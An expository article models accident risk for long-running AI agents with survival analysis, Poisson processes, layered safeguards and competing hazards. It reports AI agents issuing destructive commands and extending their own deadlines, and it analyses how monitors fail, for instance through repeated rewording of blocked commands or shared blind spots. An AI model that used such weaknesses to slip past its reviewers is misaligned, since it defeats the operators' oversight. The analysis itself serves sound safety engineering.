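# Stochastic models of hazard exposure and safeguard failure for long-running AI agents

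## Long-running agents, hazards and safeguards

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model uses tools to take actions, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message. After each action, the model looks at the result and chooses the next one based on what it has seen so far. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "harness" for the software that carries out the tool calls and keeps this loop going. An agent's bad command takes effect immediately, whereas a chatbot's bad answer has no effect until someone acts on it. An agent that works for hours can issue hundreds of commands, often with nobody watching.

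Stochastic models, which incorporate chance, can estimate how likely a long-running agent is to cause an accident. They represent a run (one execution of an agent on one assignment) as a series of hazards, or occasions when something may go wrong, each with some probability that a safeguard catches it. Researchers can at least try to measure how often hazards arise and how often safeguards miss them. The chance that a ten-hour run ends badly is much harder to observe directly, so the models calculate it from those two rates.

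People who deploy agents have to decide how closely to supervise them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), an analysis of 695 documented incidents with deployed agents, describes practitioners who often have to choose between approving every step and letting the agent run and report at the end.

### One night's run

In a hypothetical case, an engineer asks a coding agent at ten in the evening to remove duplicate customer records from a copy of the company's database, then goes home. The agent spends three hours comparing records and writing and testing a script. Then the connection to the copy drops. The agent searches the configuration files for another address, finds one that works, and carries on, now connected to the live database behind the company's web shop.

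There is now a hazard, a situation that leads to harm unless something intervenes. The next command will delete forty thousand rows, but several safeguards may still stop it. The agent's account may lack permission to delete anything on the live system. A second model that reviews each action may detect that the address does not fit the assignment. Or the harness may ask for approval by phone, and the engineer, half asleep, either reads the command or just taps "yes". Any of these safeguards can fail, and the chance that one lets a dangerous action through is its miss probability, *m*.

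If every safeguard fails and the agent deletes the rows at 1:04, the run still may not contain an accident. The agent may see from the row counts that the wrong database has shrunk and restore everything from a backup before the first customer logs in. But if the backup is a week old, or the shop has already cancelled orders because the customer records are missing, the deletion has caused damage and the run contains an accident. In both cases the agent has committed a violation, which is an action whose effect lies outside what the operator allowed, whether or not it harms anyone.

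Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar real case. During a long session inside the company, its model Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software on a computing cluster). Claude had also queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automatic check flagged the commands before they executed, so this was a hazard without an accident. The article also gives a severity scale on which overwriting a scratch file rates 0, deleting rows from a production database, as in the invented engineer's case, rates 7, and leaking a company's entire source code rates 10.

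Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) model a similar chain from hazard to accident for self-driving cars in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*. Their simulated car moves at random between eight states, defined by its location, its speed and whether it needs to brake. The hazard is a need to brake, which the car detects in time, detects late or overlooks. Some overlooked hazards resolve themselves because the car in front speeds up again, and some detected hazards still end in a crash. The simulation cannot leave the accident state, so a simulated drive ends either in an accident or when its preset time is up.

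In their road model, Popov and colleagues treat a hazard as external to the car and temporary, which does not carry over well to agents. The database agent encountered its hazard while searching for a working address, so how often hazards arise depends on the agent and the assignment as well as on the surroundings. The hazard also would not have passed after a few seconds, because a wrong address stays wrong until somebody changes it.

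### Failing the task and causing harm

If the agent had stopped at one o'clock and reported that the connection was down, it would have failed its task but hurt nobody. This is a safe stop. It could also have removed every duplicate from the copy and truthfully reported success, but wrecked the live database in the process. A benchmark that scores only finished work would count the first run as a failure and the second as a success, so success rates are a poor proxy for accident rates. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* counts a breakdown between person and agent as a failure when it has negative consequences for the people who use or encounter the agent, which is closer to the definition a safety model needs.

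Violations can also occur in runs that succeed and cause no harm. In the experiment behind *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), five agents each completed a research paper. In three of the runs, the harness automatically shortened the agent's conversation to save space, and the agent then mistook an old message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. One agent noticed and withdrew the extra entry. The extensions harmed nobody, and whether they count as violations depends on how strictly the operator meant the deadline, so anyone counting violations has to settle such cases beforehand.

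### The survival function and the hazard rate

Let *T* be the moment of the first accident in a run. The survival function is the chance of getting past time *t* without one:

S(t) = P(T > t)

The survival function S(t) starts at 1 and never increases. If 930 of 1,000 comparable runs are still accident-free after seven hours, S(7) is about 0.93.

The hazard rate looks only at the runs that have come this far. It is the chance of an accident in the next short stretch of time, given that none has happened yet, divided by the length of the stretch:

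h(t) = P(T ≤ t + Δ | T > t) / Δ, for a very small Δ

The condition "given that none has happened yet" makes a large difference. For example, far fewer people die at 100 than at 80 because few live to 100, but those who do are much more likely to die within the year.

A hazard rate is different from a hazard. In the story, the hazard is the live address the agent holds. The hazard rate is a number, such as 0.01 accidents per hour, and it exists during quiet hours too. It rises sharply during the minutes when the agent holds the wrong address.

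If the hazard rate has the same value λ throughout the run, the survival function is the exponential curve:

S(t) = e^(−λt)

With λ at 0.01 per hour, a seven-hour run has about a 7% chance of an accident and a seventy-hour run about a 50% chance. A constant rate also means that an agent's past doesn't affect its risk, so an agent six hours into its work is as likely to have an accident in the next hour as one that has just started. This is a strong assumption for agents, whose early mistakes can stay in their files, but it leaves only one number to estimate, which explains much of the curve's popularity.

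Other fields already use this mathematics. Reliability engineers use it to model the time until a component breaks and the value of backup components. Medical statisticians developed survival analysis for patients, including those who leave a trial before anything has happened to them. Statisticians would likewise call an agent run censored if it reaches its time limit without an accident, because its eventual outcome is unknown. Vehicle safety added the separation of hazards from accidents, which can be far less frequent. In the data of Popov and colleagues, cars driving fast on open road started braking at an estimated rate of about 170 times per hour. To match the average German driver, a self-driving car needs fewer than one accident per 100,000 hours. At those rates, there would be on the order of ten million braking events, most of them presumably mild, for each accident.

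### Hours, tool calls and decisions

A hazard rate is the number of hazards divided by exposure, the amount of opportunity for hazards in a run. Exposure can be counted in several ways. Suppose that one hazard appeared in the invented run, that the run lasted seven hours, and that the agent was active for four of them and made 280 tool calls, 14 of which could delete or overwrite data.

| Unit of exposure | Amount in the run | Hazards per unit |
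|---|---|---|
| Hour on the clock | 7 | 0.14 |
| Hour of agent activity | 4 | 0.25 |
| Tool call | 280 | 0.004 |
| Safety-critical decision | 14 | 0.07 |

All four rates describe the same night, but they respond differently when something changes. If a faster model makes the same 280 calls in half the time, the rate per call stays the same but the hourly rates double, even though the database is in no more danger than before.

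Clock time is the easiest unit of exposure to record, but probably the worst to use. In the coding sessions recorded by SyFI TraceLab, waiting for the human takes up 91.6% of the elapsed time, which leaves about five minutes of agent work in the average hour. Much of the waiting comes from sessions that people left open for hours or days, but it still takes up 64.3% of the time when every gap is capped at one hour. Unattended agents also slow down. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) ran agents for tens of hours and reset each session every hour, because the agents otherwise became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. A drop in the accident rate late in a run may therefore only mean that the agent was doing little.

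Tool calls track an agent's activity better than elapsed time does. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.5 million sessions of the coding agent GitHub Copilot from the first week of June 2026. The median session had 13 tool calls and lasted 4.2 minutes, while the mean session had 43.6 calls and lasted 62.6 minutes. That is about three calls a minute for the median session and 0.7 for the mean, so an hourly rate estimated from short sessions would be badly wrong for long ones.

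Most tool calls cannot do much damage. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classed only 0.8% as apparently irreversible. Copilot is a different product, but if the same share held there, it would take roughly one irreversible action every three sessions. Irreversible actions are the natural unit for a safety model, but someone has to identify them first. In Anthropic's study, Claude labelled the calls and could not tell real actions from those in a test.

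Once the unit is fixed, the rate still depends on how much exposure is counted in the denominator. In the driving data of Popov and colleagues, braking during fast driving at an intersection occurs only twice, yet its estimated rate is 1,800 per hour. Leaving the intersection at speed occurs 2,599 times and has a rate of 948 per hour. The estimate seems to use only the waiting times that ended in the event, which average two seconds for braking, and to leave out all the driving in which the event did not occur. An agent study that timed only the runs with accidents would make the same error.

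### How long agents work unattended

A study Anthropic published in February 2026 measured the length of turns in Claude Code, its coding agent. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had barely changed in months. The 99.9th percentile, the length only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell to about 42. Anthropic suspects that a doubling of the user base and the end of the holiday period and its hobby projects contributed to the dip. These are elapsed times, whereas the better-known task time horizons measure how long a task would take a person.

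The newer Copilot data have a similar distribution. Liu and colleagues report a median turn of 63 seconds and a mean of 396. Unusually, the mean is higher than the 90th percentile, which is 392 seconds. Their percentiles imply that the longest tenth of turns accounts for at least two-thirds of all running time. Most of the exposure therefore comes from a small group of long turns, and the typical turn hardly matters for accident risk.

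Heavy users add to this by running agents in parallel. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 11 June 2026, turns of Codex, OpenAI's agent, ran for a total of 2.5 hours for the median OpenAI employee and about 71 hours at the 99th percentile, equivalent to three agents running around the clock. Totals outside OpenAI were substantially lower. Adding up time across parallel agents is the right way to measure exposure, because three agents working for an hour have three hours' worth of chances to go wrong, but the total cannot be used to determine how long any single run lasted.

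Since then, the default supervision of Claude Code has changed. Users previously approved each action by default. Since August 2026, new sessions on most plans have defaulted to auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions and blocks those that look harmful. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, reports that auto mode made the time between interruptions nine times longer across all Claude Code usage. The article gives no absolute times and does not define an interruption, so multiplying February's 45 seconds by nine would be a mistake. Part of the increase must come from the missing approval prompts, and it need not mean that the agent has taken on longer tasks. The amount of work done between human checks has certainly grown.

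Real agents have run for as long as the invented one. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro told Vorwerck about an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three sets of code changes ready in the morning. The five paper-writing agents in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* were active for 6.5 to 11.7 hours before producing their first drafts, without asking for permission.

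Operators do not fully control these durations. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told agents how long to work, from about a minute to several days. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra typically missed the requested time by a factor of 1.2, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by a factor of 2.9. With an error of 2.9, a two-hour assignment could end after about forty minutes or last nearly six hours.

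Some agents now have no planned end. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, a software-design article updated in November 2026, covers tasks that last days or weeks. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), from the same month, covers agents that "run indefinitely" across many sessions. The chance of an accident per run is not a useful measure for agents with no planned end, because the survival curve eventually approaches zero under any constant hazard rate above zero. Operators have to ask instead about accidents per month or per thousand risky decisions.

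## How accident risk grows with running time and shrinks with safeguards

A short calculation gives the chance of an accident by any given time from the rate of hazards and the miss probabilities of the safeguards. Operators can also work backwards to find how many safeguards a run of a given length needs.

### Hazards as a Poisson process

The Poisson process is the standard model for events that arrive at random. A textbook chapter from MIT OpenCourseWare shows how to build one from coin flips. We divide the run into slots of, say, one minute and flip a heavily biased coin in each slot, with heads meaning that a hazard arises. We then repeatedly halve both the length of the slots and the chance of heads. The average number of hazards per hour stays at λ, and in the limit the hazards form a Poisson process.

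In such a process, the chance of a hazard in a very short stretch of length δ is about λδ, and the chance of two or more is negligible. What happens in one stretch also has no bearing on any other. The number of hazards N in T hours then follows the formula

P(N = k) = (λT)^k e^(−λT) / k!

The probability of no hazards (k = 0) is e^(−λT), the exponential survival curve. If hazards arise at a rate of 0.2 per hour, an eight-hour run has 1.6 of them on average, with a 20% chance of none, a 32% chance of exactly one and a 48% chance of two or more.

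The best argument for modeling an agent's hazards as a Poisson process is that they come from many unrelated sources, such as a dropped connection, an outdated file or an ambiguous instruction. When many independent streams of rare events are combined, the result is approximately Poisson even if none of the individual streams is. The argument fails for hazards that arrive in bunches. An agent connected to the wrong database may issue twenty dangerous commands in a minute, which a Poisson process would almost never produce at these rates. The textbook's remedy for arrivals in pairs is to count each pair as one incident. The same remedy would work here, with the wrong connection counted as one hazard however many commands follow from it.

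Agents act in separate steps, so the coin flips describe them more literally than the limit does. If each of N risky decisions has a chance p of causing an accident, the probability of a run without accidents is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN) when p is small. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites two studies that estimated such per-step rates from tens of thousands of agent trajectories, but only for one behaviour, claiming a reward too early.

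Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, applies the same formula to finishing a task. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps without an error in only 36% of runs. This figure seems to be a lower bound, although Alenezi calls it an upper bound because real errors are correlated and can cascade. Suppose that half of all tasks never produce an error and the other half produce one in 10% of steps. The average is still 95% per step, but 56% of 20-step runs are now free of errors. Cascades don't change this, because they start only after a first error, and by then the run is no longer error-free.

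### Why the missed hazards are also a Poisson process

A safeguard misses each hazard with probability *m*. In a probability lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, a coin flip sends each arrival of a Poisson process into one of two streams. Here, the streams are the hazards the safeguard catches and those it misses. In a short stretch of time δ, a hazard arises with probability λδ and the safeguard misses it with probability *m*, so the chance of a missed hazard is λmδ. The chance of two misses in the same stretch remains negligible, and separate stretches remain independent because both the arrivals and the coin flips are independent. The missed hazards therefore form a Poisson process with the lower rate λm.

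The proof requires the safeguard to miss hazards independently at random. A safeguard that let through exactly every tenth hazard would also miss 10%, but its misses would be more evenly spaced, and just after one, another would be unlikely for a while. With random misses, the risk doesn't depend on when the last miss happened. The misses must also be independent of the timing of the hazards. If a person approves harmless commands for three hours and gradually stops reading them, the chance of missing the next hazard depends on how long it takes to arrive, and the proof no longer applies.

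A second safeguard acts on the hazards the first one missed, which reduces the accident rate to λm². With *n* safeguards that each miss a hazard with probability *m*, independently of one another, the accident rate is λm^n. If their miss probabilities differ, the product of those probabilities replaces m^n.

The textbook also proves that the two streams are independent. If λ is known, the number of hazards caught during a night gives no information about the number missed. In practice nobody knows λ exactly, and ten blocked commands suggest that it is higher than the operator believed, so it is still a good idea to search the logs for commands that got through.

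### The chance of an accident by time T

A run is free of accidents until time T if the process of missed hazards has produced nothing by then. Hence

P(accident by T) = 1 − exp(−λ m^n T)

In the table below, hazards occur at a rate of 0.2 per hour and each safeguard layer misses one hazard in ten. Both numbers are illustrative and were not measured on a real agent.

| Layers | 1 hour | 8 hours | 40 hours | 400 hours |
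|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 80% | 99.97% | about 100% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 15% | 55% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 0.20% | 1.6% | 7.7% | 55% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 0.16% | 0.80% | 7.7% |
| 4 | 0.002% | 0.016% | 0.08% | 0.80% |

With one layer, the risk of at least one accident is about 2% in an hour, 15% in a working day and 55% in a working week. While the risk is small, it grows in proportion to time. Later it grows more slowly, because more of the new accidents happen in runs that have already had one. Over 40 hours, there are 0.8 missed hazards per run on average, but only 55% of runs have any.

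With three layers of safeguards, underestimating how often each layer misses a hazard matters more than underestimating how often hazards occur. If hazards are twice as frequent as estimated, the accident rate doubles. If each layer misses 20% of hazards instead of the estimated 10%, the accident rate rises eightfold, and the 40-hour risk goes from 0.8% to 6.2%. Estimates of the miss rate need to be more precise when a safety argument relies on more layers.

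Both inputs must also describe the same hazards. The driving data of Popov and colleagues imply about 17 million braking events for each accident that the target allows. If every one of those events would end in a crash unless a safeguard caught it, a car would need eight independent layers, each with a miss probability of 0.1, to meet the target. That is far too many, given how mild most braking presumably is. An agent operator can make the same mistake by counting every odd-looking command as a hazard and then using a miss probability measured only on blatantly destructive commands.

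### When the rates vary

Hazards seldom arise at a steady pace. Reading files is safer than editing a live database, and an agent may do each for part of a run. For rates that follow a known schedule, the textbook replaces λT with the area under the curve of the rate. With safeguards whose miss probability may also vary, this area is

H = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t) m(t)^n dt, and P(accident by T) = 1 − e^(−H)

H is the cumulative hazard, the average number of missed hazards by time T. Suppose missed hazards occur at a rate of 0.01 per hour for most of a seven-hour run, but at 6 per hour during the five minutes when the agent is connected to a live database. Those five minutes add 0.5 to H and the rest of the run adds 0.07, so the chance of an accident is about 43%. The chance is the same whether the five minutes come early or late in the run.

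Rates, unlike probabilities, can be far above 1. Popov and colleagues use a rate of 4,500 per hour for an overlooked hazard at high speed either ending in a crash or being noticed late, which means that one of these happens after 0.8 seconds on average.

The same formula appears in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), where it gives the probability of a catastrophe during the development of very capable AI. That model adds two kinds of hazard: state hazard, which accumulates with the time spent operating AI at some level of capability, and step hazard, which accumulates with each gain in capability, however quickly it comes. Agent runs plausibly have both. An open connection to a live system adds risk for as long as it stays open, while each deletion adds risk regardless of how long the run takes. A faster agent would therefore reduce the risk from the connection but not from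 the deletions.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also measures safety knowledge on a scale where adding ln 2, or about 0.69, halves the hazard. On the same scale, a safeguard layer that misses half of all hazards adds 0.69, and one that misses a tenth adds 2.3.

The formula for H applies only when the schedule is fixed in advance. In a real run, chance affects whether the agent reaches the live database, so the accident risk is an average over runs with and without that access. Rates that depend on the agent's earlier actions in the run require a different model.

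### How many layers a longer run needs

An operator who will accept an accident in at most a share ε of runs can solve the basic formula for *n*. The condition is

1 − exp(−λ m^n T) ≤ ε

Moving the exponential to one side and taking logarithms gives λ m^n T ≤ −ln(1 − ε). For small ε the right-hand side is almost exactly ε. Dividing by λT and taking logarithms once more gives

n ≥ ln( λT / −ln(1 − ε) ) / ln(1/m)

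With a tolerance of 1%, the illustrative agent needs at least 2.9 layers for a 40-hour run, which rounds up to three, and at least 3.9 for a 400-hour run, which rounds up to four. The required number of layers grows with the logarithm of duration, so each additional layer allows a run ten times as long. This is the most encouraging result in the basic model, since it implies that a modest number of mediocre safeguards could make very long runs safe.

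When layers are weak, a longer run requires more additional layers. If each layer misses half of all hazards, the 40-hour run needs ten layers and the 400-hour run needs thirteen, because each added layer offsets only a doubling of the duration.

A risk tolerance set per run can also be misleading when there are many runs. Ten 40-hour runs with a 1% risk each have a combined risk of almost 10%, so splitting a long assignment into shorter runs can bring each one within the tolerance without reducing the total risk. A company that runs a hundred agents for 40 hours each and wants at most a 1% chance of any accident needs five layers of safeguards, because the total running time is 4,000 hours.

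The logarithm depends on a long list of assumptions:

- Hazards arise one at a time and independently of one another, at a constant rate or on a known schedule.
- Every hazard has to pass every layer, and meets each of them once. If an agent rewords a blocked command and tries five times, and each verdict is a fresh coin flip, it gets past a layer with *m* = 0.1 with a probability of 41%.
- The miss probability is the same for all kinds of hazard and does not change during the run.
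- Whether one layer misses a hazard has no bearing on whether the next one does. A single cause that defeats all layers at once would put a floor under the risk that no additional layer could lower.
- A missed hazard always causes harm, so that luck and timely repair play no part.
- A blocked hazard is over, and the run continues as if it had never arisen.
- Adding a layer does not change how often hazards arise. If people give agents riskier work because the safeguards look strong, λ goes up.
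- There is always another layer to add, as good as the existing ones.

Some of these assumptions make the estimated risk too high, because not every miss causes harm, and when hazards cluster in a few runs, more runs encounter none. Others make it too low by ignoring repeated attempts and shared causes of failure. For long runs, the weakest assumption is probably the last one, because after a permission rule, a reviewing model and a person, it is hard to think of a fourth safeguard that is equally good and does not rely on the same information.

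### Layers of protection analysis

Chemical engineers have used this arithmetic since the 1990s, when an industry body, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, developed layers of protection analysis with companies including Dow. The analyst picks one kind of accident and lists the events that could start it, with a yearly frequency for each. The analyst then multiplies each frequency by the failure probabilities of the layers that could stop that event from causing the accident, and compares the resulting accident rate with a target. If the rate is too high, the plant needs another layer or a better one.

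Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, works through an example modelled on Buncefield, a British fuel depot where an overfilled petrol tank led to a large explosion in December 2005. The example has three safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. They are an alarm that a control-room operator answers, a level check by a second operator, and an automatic trip that stops the filling.

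| Starting event | Per year | Layers counted | Explosions per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level gauge sticks or reads low | 0.014 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Staff line up the wrong tank | 0.25 | 3 | 6.0 |
| Staff miscalculate the free space | 0.25 | 3 | 6.0 |
| Ship delivers too much fuel | 0.25 | 3 | 6.0 |
| Inlet valve fails open | 0.003 | 2 | 0.7 |

Staff line up the wrong tank once in 200 attempts, and the depot fills a tank 50 times a year, so this error occurs on average 0.25 times a year. Exposure to human error is therefore counted in attempts. Equipment faults count only during the 13.7% of the year when a tank is being filled. The last column also includes the probability of ignition (80%) and of the calm weather that a vapour cloud needs to build up (3%). An agent model could use similar factors to account for missed hazards that turn out to be harmless.

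Chambers gives the alarm no credit when the gauge sticks, because the alarm takes its reading from the same gauge. This is a crude but sound way to handle a shared component. A reviewing model that sees only the agent's summary of a command should also get no credit when the hazard is the agent misunderstanding that command.

The five rows add up to 22 explosions per million years, against a target of 0.1. To meet the target, a further layer could fail at most once in 219 demands. An analyst who looked only at the worst row would allow one failure in 60, and the depot's explosion rate would remain well above the target. Agents have the same problem when some hazards bypass part of their protection. Suppose the illustrative agent has two layers, but a quarter of its hazards go through a tool that only one of them covers. Its accident rate rises from 0.002 to 0.0065 per hour, and its 40-hour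 risk rises from 7.7% to 23%. The poorly covered quarter causes about three-quarters of the accidents, so fully covering that tool would help more than adding a third layer for the other hazards.

Engineers call a safeguard's miss probability its probability of failure on demand. The standard IEC 61508 divides these probabilities into four safety integrity levels. A level 1 system fails on between one in ten and one in a hundred demands, and each further level is ten times stricter, up to level 4 with fewer than one failure in 10,000. In the Buncefield example, the worst row alone requires a level 1 system, and the full sum requires level 2. For safeguards that operate continuously, the levels limit dangerous failures per hour instead. The per-demand scale fits a reviewer that checks individual commands, while the hourly scale fits a sandbox that continuously cuts the agent off from the network.

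People who copy the method could repeat mistakes made in applying it to real plants. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 analyses that fuel companies had submitted to the British safety regulator after Buncefield. Analysts usually took the failure probability of 0.1 for alarms and operators from a standard, without evidence from the site. Many did not show that their layers were independent, and the same level sensor or controller often seemed to serve more than one layer. In none of the analyses did they explain how they had searched for starting events, and in only one did they test how much the result changed with its inputs. One company had counted staff training and emergency procedures as risk reductions, which together made its risk look ten times lower. Chambers and colleagues recommended removing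 both from the calculation.

These analysts could draw on decades of experience with valves and sensors. An unsupported 0.1 would be even harder to defend for agents, and analysts would have the same incentive to use it.

### Faults that stay hidden until a test

A safeguard can also stop working without anyone noticing. A shutdown valve may seize up and sit idle for months before someone needs it. Suppose that such faults occur at a rate *f* and that a test every τ hours finds and fixes them. At time *t* after a test, the chance that the safeguard is out of order is 1 − e^(−ft), or roughly *ft* if faults are rare. This chance climbs steadily from zero to *f*τ, so its average is

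average unavailability ≈ fτ / 2

This applies to the software around an AI reviewer. Suppose the harness skips the review whenever the reviewing model fails to respond, and a fault that causes this occurs once in 1,000 hours. With a weekly test, the reviewer is out of action about 8% of the time. If it misses 10% of hazards when it works, its overall miss probability is about 17%. Testing daily would reduce this to about 11%, and an automatic test would use almost no resources.

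When several layers are tested at the same moment, multiplying their average chances of being broken underestimates the chance that all are broken at once. Even if they develop faults independently, all are most likely to be broken just before the next test. For two layers, averaging (*ft*)² over the test interval gives (*f*τ)²/3, whereas multiplying the two averages gives (*f*τ)²/4, so the true chance is a third higher than the product. With three layers, it is twice the product. Staggering the tests makes it less likely that all the layers are broken together.

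Testing a safeguard can damage it or miss faults. Lecture slides on reliability from MIT OpenCourseWare list several ways this happens: the test introduces defects or doesn't cover some failure modes, or staff test the wrong component or reconnect the safeguard incorrectly afterwards. For an AI reviewer, a ping confirms only that the service responds. Sending a known dangerous command is a better test because it confirms that the reviewer still blocks that command, but it gives little evidence about dangers outside the test set.

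### Software that judges text

Most of these methods also apply to AI reviewers. Operators can list the ways an agent could cause a given accident, add up their rates, and give no credit to a layer that depends on whatever has just failed. Test intervals make sense for crashes, timeouts and wrong settings. The probability of failure on demand also still applies, but it means something different for a model that reads commands than for a valve.

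A valve wears out, and whether it is stuck on a given day has little to do with why someone needs it. A reviewing model doesn't wear out, but it may misread a certain kind of command from the start and miss that kind nearly every time. The randomness then comes mainly from which commands the agent issues, so the miss probability *m* is an average over a particular mix of commands. If the agent moves from web development to database work, *m* can double even if the reviewer hasn't changed. Permission rules are the extreme case, with a miss probability of 0 for commands they cover and 1 for those they don't.

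Periodic tests are also less useful against this kind of failure. If the model always gives the same verdict on the same command, repeating a test will produce the same result. Repairing a valve returns it to its original condition, but an AI reviewer with a blind spot had it from the start, so there is no better condition to restore. Retraining produces a new reviewer whose miss probability nobody has measured yet.

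Safety integrity levels are the hardest to apply to AI agents. IEC 61508 treats random hardware failures separately from systematic ones, such as design mistakes. For systematic failures, it relies heavily on a disciplined development process. Estimating a level for complex software is difficult even when engineers wrote every line of it. An AI reviewer that catches 95% of the dangerous commands in a test has a failure rate in the level 1 range, but that result alone does not qualify it for level 1. In the fuel industry, alarms and trips that do not conform to the relevant standard are assigned a failure probability of at least 0.1, whatever the operator believes about them. A similar minimum would be a sensible default for AI reviewers, though some may fail more often than that.

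### What extra layers cost in false alarms

So far every additional layer has been free. In reality each one also stops some harmless actions. If a layer wrongly blocks a harmless action with probability *a*, and any layer can block on its own, then *n* independent layers block it with probability

1 − (1 − a)^n

which is close to *na* when *a* is small. The accident rate falls exponentially with the number of layers while false alarms rise roughly in proportion to it. But an agent takes far more harmless actions than dangerous ones, so even a small *a* adds up. The engineer's database agent made 280 tool calls in four active hours, or 70 per hour. At that pace a 40-hour run has 2,800 calls. The next table adds an assumed false-alarm probability of 1% per layer to the illustrative agent with its 0.2 hazards per hour.

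| Layer added | Extra false alarms in 40 hours | Accidents prevented, on average | False alarms per accident prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 28 | 7.2 | 4 |
| 2nd | 28 | 0.72 | 39 |
| 3rd | 27 | 0.072 | 380 |
| 4th | 27 | 0.0072 | 3,800 |

Each layer causes about as many false alarms as the one before it but has only a tenth as many accidents left to prevent. Whether the fourth layer is worth having depends on how much damage an accident would do. Almost four thousand interruptions are far too many to save a scratch file but may be justified to save a company's production database. False alarms can also weaken the safeguard if a person reviews them, because someone who has dismissed eighty in a week may not read the next one carefully.

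Operators can reduce false alarms by checking fewer actions. Only 14 of the database agent's 280 calls could delete or overwrite data. If three layers examined only calls of this kind, a 40-hour run would have about four false alarms instead of 83. This is worthwhile only if the examined calls include the dangerous ones, because no layer would check the rest.

Another option, common in industrial plants, is voting. Three reviewers examine each action, and the harness blocks it only if at least two object. With the same illustrative numbers, this arrangement misses 2.8% of hazards and wrongly blocks 0.03% of harmless actions, both lower than the rates for a single reviewer. Over 40 hours, it would produce about one false alarm and carry a 20% accident risk, compared with a 0.8% risk if any one of the three could block an action alone.

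## Runs that can end in completion, a safe stop or a violation

The basic model keeps a run going until its time is up, so under a constant hazard rate an accident becomes almost certain if the time limit is long enough. Most real runs finish long before that. An agent that completes its job in twenty minutes, or gives up and says so, has no further chance to do harm during that run. The danger of a long time limit therefore depends partly on how quickly runs end harmlessly.

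### The competing-hazards model

Mohamed Aly Bouke's *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* models runs that can end in completion, a safe stop or a violation. It measures a run in attempts, up to a budget K set by the operator. An attempt may be a tool call, a turn or a submitted solution, as long as the unit stays the same. The model predicts violations rather than accidents. Each attempt has one of five results.

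| Result | Probability | The database agent after losing its connection |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | s | It reconnects to the copy and finishes the job |
| Safe stop | g | It reports that the connection is down and ends its run |
| Violation | e | It deletes rows from the live database |
| Termination | d | A monitor shuts the run down |
| Continuation | 1 − s − g − e − d | It looks for another address |

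A command that the permission system refuses counts as continuation, because it has no effect and the agent can try something else. Each probability applies only to runs still going when the attempt begins, so it is a hazard rate per attempt. These rates are the "hazards" in the model's name, and they compete because each run can have only one ending.

For a violation to happen at attempt t, the run must first get through t − 1 attempts without ending. If h is the sum s + g + e + d, the run survives each attempt with probability 1 − h. Adding up the chances over all attempts gives the cumulative incidence, the probability of a violation within the budget:

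F(K) = Σ eₜ (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₜ₋₁), summed from t = 1 to K

If the rates stay constant, this is a geometric series with a simple sum:

F(K) = (e/h) [1 − (1 − h)^K]

The bracketed term is the chance that the run has ended in any way by attempt K, and e/h is the share of endings that are violations. As the budget grows, the bracketed term approaches 1, so F(K) levels off at e/h.

Suppose an agent has e = 0.001, s = 0.02 and g = 0.01, with no monitor. Then h is 0.031, the average run lasts about 32 attempts, and the chance of a violation never exceeds 3.2%, however large the budget. If violations were the only possible ending, the chance of one within a thousand attempts would be 63%.

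Under a finite budget, the risk depends on more than the ratio e/h. In one of Bouke's examples, violation and completion are equally likely and nothing else can end the run, so half of all runs eventually end in a violation. The risk of a violation within ten attempts is 9.2% when both rates are 0.01 and 44.6% when both are 0.10, because far more runs end within ten attempts at the higher rates.

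### The largest budget within a tolerance

An operator who accepts a violation in at most a share ε of runs needs F(K) ≤ ε. Rearranging gives (1 − h)^K ≥ 1 − εh/e. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − h), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the largest allowed budget:

K ≤ ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down

If ε is at least e/h, every budget is acceptable. For the example agent, a 1% tolerance allows 11 attempts, with a risk of 0.94%. A twelfth attempt would raise the risk to 1.02%. The next table compares this agent with others that have the same e but face an impossible task, so s is zero.

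| Task and agent | Risk in 10 attempts | Risk in 100 | Risk with no cap | Budget for 1% | Budget for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable, g = 0.01 | 0.87% | 3.1% | 3.2% | 11 | no limit |
| Impossible, g = 0.01 | 0.95% | 6.1% | 9.1% | 10 | 72 |
| Impossible, g = 0.05 | 0.80% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 13 | no limit |
| Impossible, never stops | 1.0% | 9.5% | 100% | 10 | 51 |

Under a strict tolerance, completion and safe stops have little effect. Most runs are still going after ten attempts, so the risk is roughly e times K and the budget is close to ε/e. Completion and safe stops matter more in long runs. Without a cap, making the task impossible almost triples the example agent's risk, from 3.2% to 9.1%. Raising the safe-stop rate from 0.01 to 0.05 then lowers the risk to 2.0%. An agent that never gives up on an impossible task will eventually commit a violation if its budget is large enough.

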